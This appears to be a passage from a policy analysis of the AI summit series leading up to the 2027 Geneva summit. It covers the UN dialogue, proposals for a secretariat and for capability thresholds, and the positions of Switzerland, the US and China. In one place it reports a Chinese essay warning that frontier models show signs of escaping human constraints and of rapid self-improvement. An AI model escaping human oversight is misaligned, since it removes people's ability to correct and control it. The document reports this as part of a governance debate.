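Politics explains better than the summit format why the summits went from promising thresholds in Seoul to not naming a hazard in Paris and New Delhi. It explains less well why governments that wanted thresholds put nobody in charge of writing them. A standing body would at least have had to report that the work was unfinished.

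### The UN has a secretariat but no red lines

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a useful comparison because it already has much of what reformers want for the summits. The General Assembly set it up by consensus in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A joint secretariat supports the co-chairs, and the next session is already scheduled for 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York.

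The Dialogue did not produce red lines. Participants discussed four themes: the opportunities and wider effects of AI, the divide between countries that have it and countries that don't, human rights, and "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". The co-chairs afterwards listed four areas of emerging convergence. Three of these match the first three themes, but none matches the safety theme. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

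The Dialogue is only partly a test of the format, because it is not a negotiating forum. Each session ends with a co-chairs' summary that commits nobody. But governments chose that design, which suggests that many did not want to negotiate. A secretariat and a fixed calendar can keep a subject on the agenda, but governments still have to want an agreement.

The UN's scientific panel launched its preliminary report on 1 July, more than four months after the New Delhi summit, where the organisers of the *Global Call* had hoped to use the panel's work. The *Global Call* set a deadline of the end of 2026, and there will be no other summit before then at which governments could act on the report.

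### What each case predicts for Geneva

If the summit format is the main obstacle, the Geneva text will follow the host's theme whatever the major powers think. Governments will praise new initiatives, barely mention what they endorsed in New Delhi, and leave the next steps to the Emirati hosts of the following summit. Even a friendlier American government would not change much, because nobody would have done the technical work on thresholds beforehand.

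If politics is the main obstacle, what governments agree on will depend on Washington and Beijing. If both want to keep the most capable models away from people trying to make weapons, governments could agree on a sentence about it in a few weeks, as they did on harder wording in Seoul. A new track or secretariat won't help if either country refuses.

The most informative result would be a text that names specific dangers even though Switzerland has changed nothing about how the summits work, which would be strong evidence for the political explanation. If both powers publicly supported a limit and governments still left it out, the format would look more to blame. Another vague declaration after a year of mixed signals from both capitals would fit either explanation, and is also the most likely result.

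### Proposed repairs

A week before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed changes to how the summits work. Its 30 authors included Bengio, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, so the proposal had some support in both China and the West. Its central recommendation was to keep the series focused on advanced AI. AIGI, the Oxford research group that led the work, said this was because no other forum deals specifically with frontier systems. The summits would have two tracks, one of them for high-stakes safety.

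Such a track would let a smaller group of officials with technical knowledge work on thresholds while the host pursued its own interests in the other track. France could have held its investment events, and India its sessions on languages and healthcare, without displacing the safety work. But the safety track needs a mandate that the host cannot rewrite. India's working group on safe and trusted AI agreed easily on its deliverables, but they did not include thresholds. Countries outside the smaller group might also resent limits they had no part in setting.

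A standing secretariat with a few permanent staff could keep the files, organise work between summits and show each new host what its predecessors left unfinished. At an online workshop in May 2026, Switzerland's BAKOM said it wanted continuity between summits and was considering how to institutionalise the series without duplicating the UN's work, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). A cheaper option would be for the previous, current and next hosts to share the job. Switzerland already plans to work with the United Arab Emirates, and Japan has also expressed interest in hosting a later summit.

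A secretariat works for its members, though, so if the governments that paid for it did not want thresholds, its staff could only record that.

Participants in the same workshop, who came mostly from civil society, research, business and government, asked for a public register to track progress on past commitments. Each entry would have a named owner and a timeline, with reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. One model they discussed was the traffic-light system used to track recommendations from UN reviews of countries' human rights records. A group from Asia suggested requiring anyone who makes a commitment at the summit to name its owner and a way to review it.

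That rule would have exposed the main weakness of the Seoul plan, its lack of a named owner, on the day ministers adopted it. But monitoring works best on promises that are already specific, and governments might respond to the register by promising less. Nobody can give a red light to the New Delhi pledge to advance "our shared aspirations", so a government that wants to avoid bad marks would have good reason to make more pledges like it.

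The safety institutes could draft the thresholds, since they employ people who test models. Bengüsu Özcan had wanted them to share a research agenda on thresholds with the companies. For biological weapons, they could start by agreeing on one test, such as how many steps of a harmless laboratory task a novice completes with a model's help. Institutes in several countries would run the test on the same models and compare results. Once the results matched, ministers would decide what score was too high and what a developer had to do if its model reached that score.

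This split makes sense because measuring a capability is technical work, while deciding how much danger to accept is political. It would also give ministers a draft to argue about, which they lacked in Paris. However, China was not among the founders of the institutes' network, so somebody would have to bring in Chinese testers. The institutes also depend on their own governments, and London and Washington have already renamed theirs to suit new priorities. A threshold for Geneva would have to be ready within about six months, and the nine months available after Seoul proved too short.

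Andrey complains that developers still largely test their own AI models, and he wants Switzerland to test them too. He suggests that the country's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity could examine models the way the Spiez Laboratory examines chemical and biological agents, producing findings that other countries would trust.

A smaller group of willing states could adopt a limit without waiting for everyone. The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, argued for this approach in a report launched in Geneva in July 2026. According to *The Essential Convergence*, a notice from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, countries that do not build frontier AI still have considerable leverage over those that do, because they control markets, energy, labour, materials and public procurement. The group's report recommends common safety standards, tests before deployment and reports of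 incidents within 72 hours, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026).

A group of countries with a large enough market could refuse to buy or admit any model that had not passed a common test. The European Union can probably do this, but a few small countries could not, because a developer might stop selling there. Controlling market access would also give the group little influence over a model that a company uses only internally. The scientists in Beijing wanted certain systems never to be built, and a purchasing rule in Europe cannot stop a laboratory in California or Hangzhou from building one.

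Switzerland could make some of these changes without other governments' approval. It could publish a progress report in its own name, as Britain published the Chair's Summary at Bletchley, and invite the institutes to prepare a draft threshold. The separate track and the secretariat would need agreement from later hosts, and a coalition of willing states would need members with large markets.

### What Switzerland has planned

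The Geneva summit will take place at the Palexpo conference centre on 21 and 22 June 2027. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and lists two priorities, AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. This restores the word "safe", which had disappeared from the New Delhi declaration, but "safe use" is so broad that it could cover both a hospital's scheduling software and a model able to design a pathogen.

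The Swiss government, the Federal Council, has appointed Fabiola Gianotti to lead the preparations. She ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, so she knows how to get rival countries to cooperate on technical work. The environment and transport ministry is in charge of the preparations, and officials estimate that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. The Federal Council promised in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that sponsors' money would not influence the agenda or the political outcomes.

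The Swiss government did not mention red lines or thresholds in either announcement, or explain who would draft a declaration and when other governments would see it. It wants "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that last beyond the summit. A series of preparatory events called Road to Geneva is open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society groups. Officials settled the texts in Paris and New Delhi early, so anyone who wants a limit in the Geneva text should probably raise it at these events, or directly with the Swiss, by the spring.

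Other remarks by Swiss officials suggest a cautious summit. Thomas Schneider, the ambassador who helps lead BAKOM's international work, said in SATW's *Geneva as a stage* (2026) that a small country cannot impose its ideas and that Switzerland would concentrate on subjects that could attract the broadest possible consensus. That is realistic, but the same approach left India's summit with the phrase "potential security aspects". Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, wants international regulation of AI to stay as lean as possible, according to *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026).

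At the UN Dialogue in July, Rösti named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He was speaking for a coalition of about 40 countries that defends freedom online, so the list may reflect the coalition's interests more than his own. Officials described a similar emphasis on international law and fundamental rights in ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). This agenda would address Amnesty's concerns more than those of the Beijing scientists.

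GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) drew on an early consultation that included a roundtable and 52 substantive written submissions. Contributors were tired of declarations and wanted tools, pilot projects and credible follow-up. The organisers concluded that Geneva should be a platform for putting trustworthy AI into practice, "not a universal treaty process". Many written submissions asked for countries to classify risks and evaluate safety in compatible ways, which shared thresholds would require, but the organisers did not include this in their key takeaways.

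Pressure for something firmer grew in the autumn. In September, Daniel Stauffacher, who founded ICT4Peace and was a moderator of that roundtable, wrote in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung that the time had come for Switzerland to act on extreme AI risks. In November he raised the same subject at a conference in Wuzhen, at the invitation of China's internet regulator and a Chinese institute, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit*. *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reported in October that members of every parliamentary group wanted the summit to focus on global AI risks.

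The government's replies have been mixed. On 13 November, Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported that the government opposed a motion calling for international rules on severe AI risks, although it partly shared the concern. Twelve days later, Andrey wrote that after initial hesitation the government was recommending that parliament accept a motion from all the parliamentary groups, which asks for ambition at the summit and matching funding. These appear to be two different motions, in which case the government is willing to put more effort into Geneva but has not accepted that the effort should produce rules.

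Andrey wants an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy, major banks and dangerous chemical and biological substances. He thinks it has to come from the Geneva summit because AI systems are becoming more powerful within weeks and months. BAKOM describes its framework as open enough to accommodate new developments.

### Signs of a change in political will

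Donald Trump's remarks in November 2026 can be read as either hopeful or gloomy. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

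The two remarks are compatible if "guardrails" means voluntary arrangements with companies, like the White House accord of September. On that reading, Trump has accepted that some AI risks need managing, which is a real change from Kratsios's dismissal of "speculative risks" in New Delhi. But he has not accepted that other countries should help decide how to manage them. As for his condition about China, an agreement that bound both countries would meet it better than American rules alone. That is the best argument a Swiss diplomat could make in Washington, though it would still have to overcome the objection to robust regulation.

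In China, the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* in the same month. The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Chinese and Western scientists had written something close to the first warning in Shanghai sixteen months earlier. However, the essay does not set China's negotiating position, and China has yet to endorse a summit text as specific as the Seoul ministers' statement.

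Leaders of other countries have moved further. *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert* (Reich, 2026) reported in September that 22 heads of state and government were using a three-point plan to urge tighter international oversight of the most capable AI systems. Critics called the plan a sham solution. Serving leaders carry more weight than the former ones who signed the *Global Call*, and 22 countries could form the core of a smaller group. But the work on thresholds failed even though 27 countries signed up to it in Seoul.

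The most specific hint of common ground comes from Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). In GCSP's *Can Wisdom Triumph Over Artificial Intelligence?*, published in August, he said the United States and China were "apparently exploring guardrails", above all to keep malign actors from obtaining the most advanced models. He gave no source, and the word "apparently" makes the claim much weaker.

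If he is right, the two governments are closest on misuse by outsiders. The Seoul ministers described that danger more fully than any other, and the scientists chose it for their London statement in April. Both governments could accept a limit on such misuse without giving up any capability. A limit on systems that copy or improve themselves would be much harder to agree on, because it would restrict what American and Chinese developers may build. The Qiushi essay shows that people close to the Chinese leadership now take the danger from such systems seriously, but Trump's November remarks do not suggest that he would accept an international rule about it.
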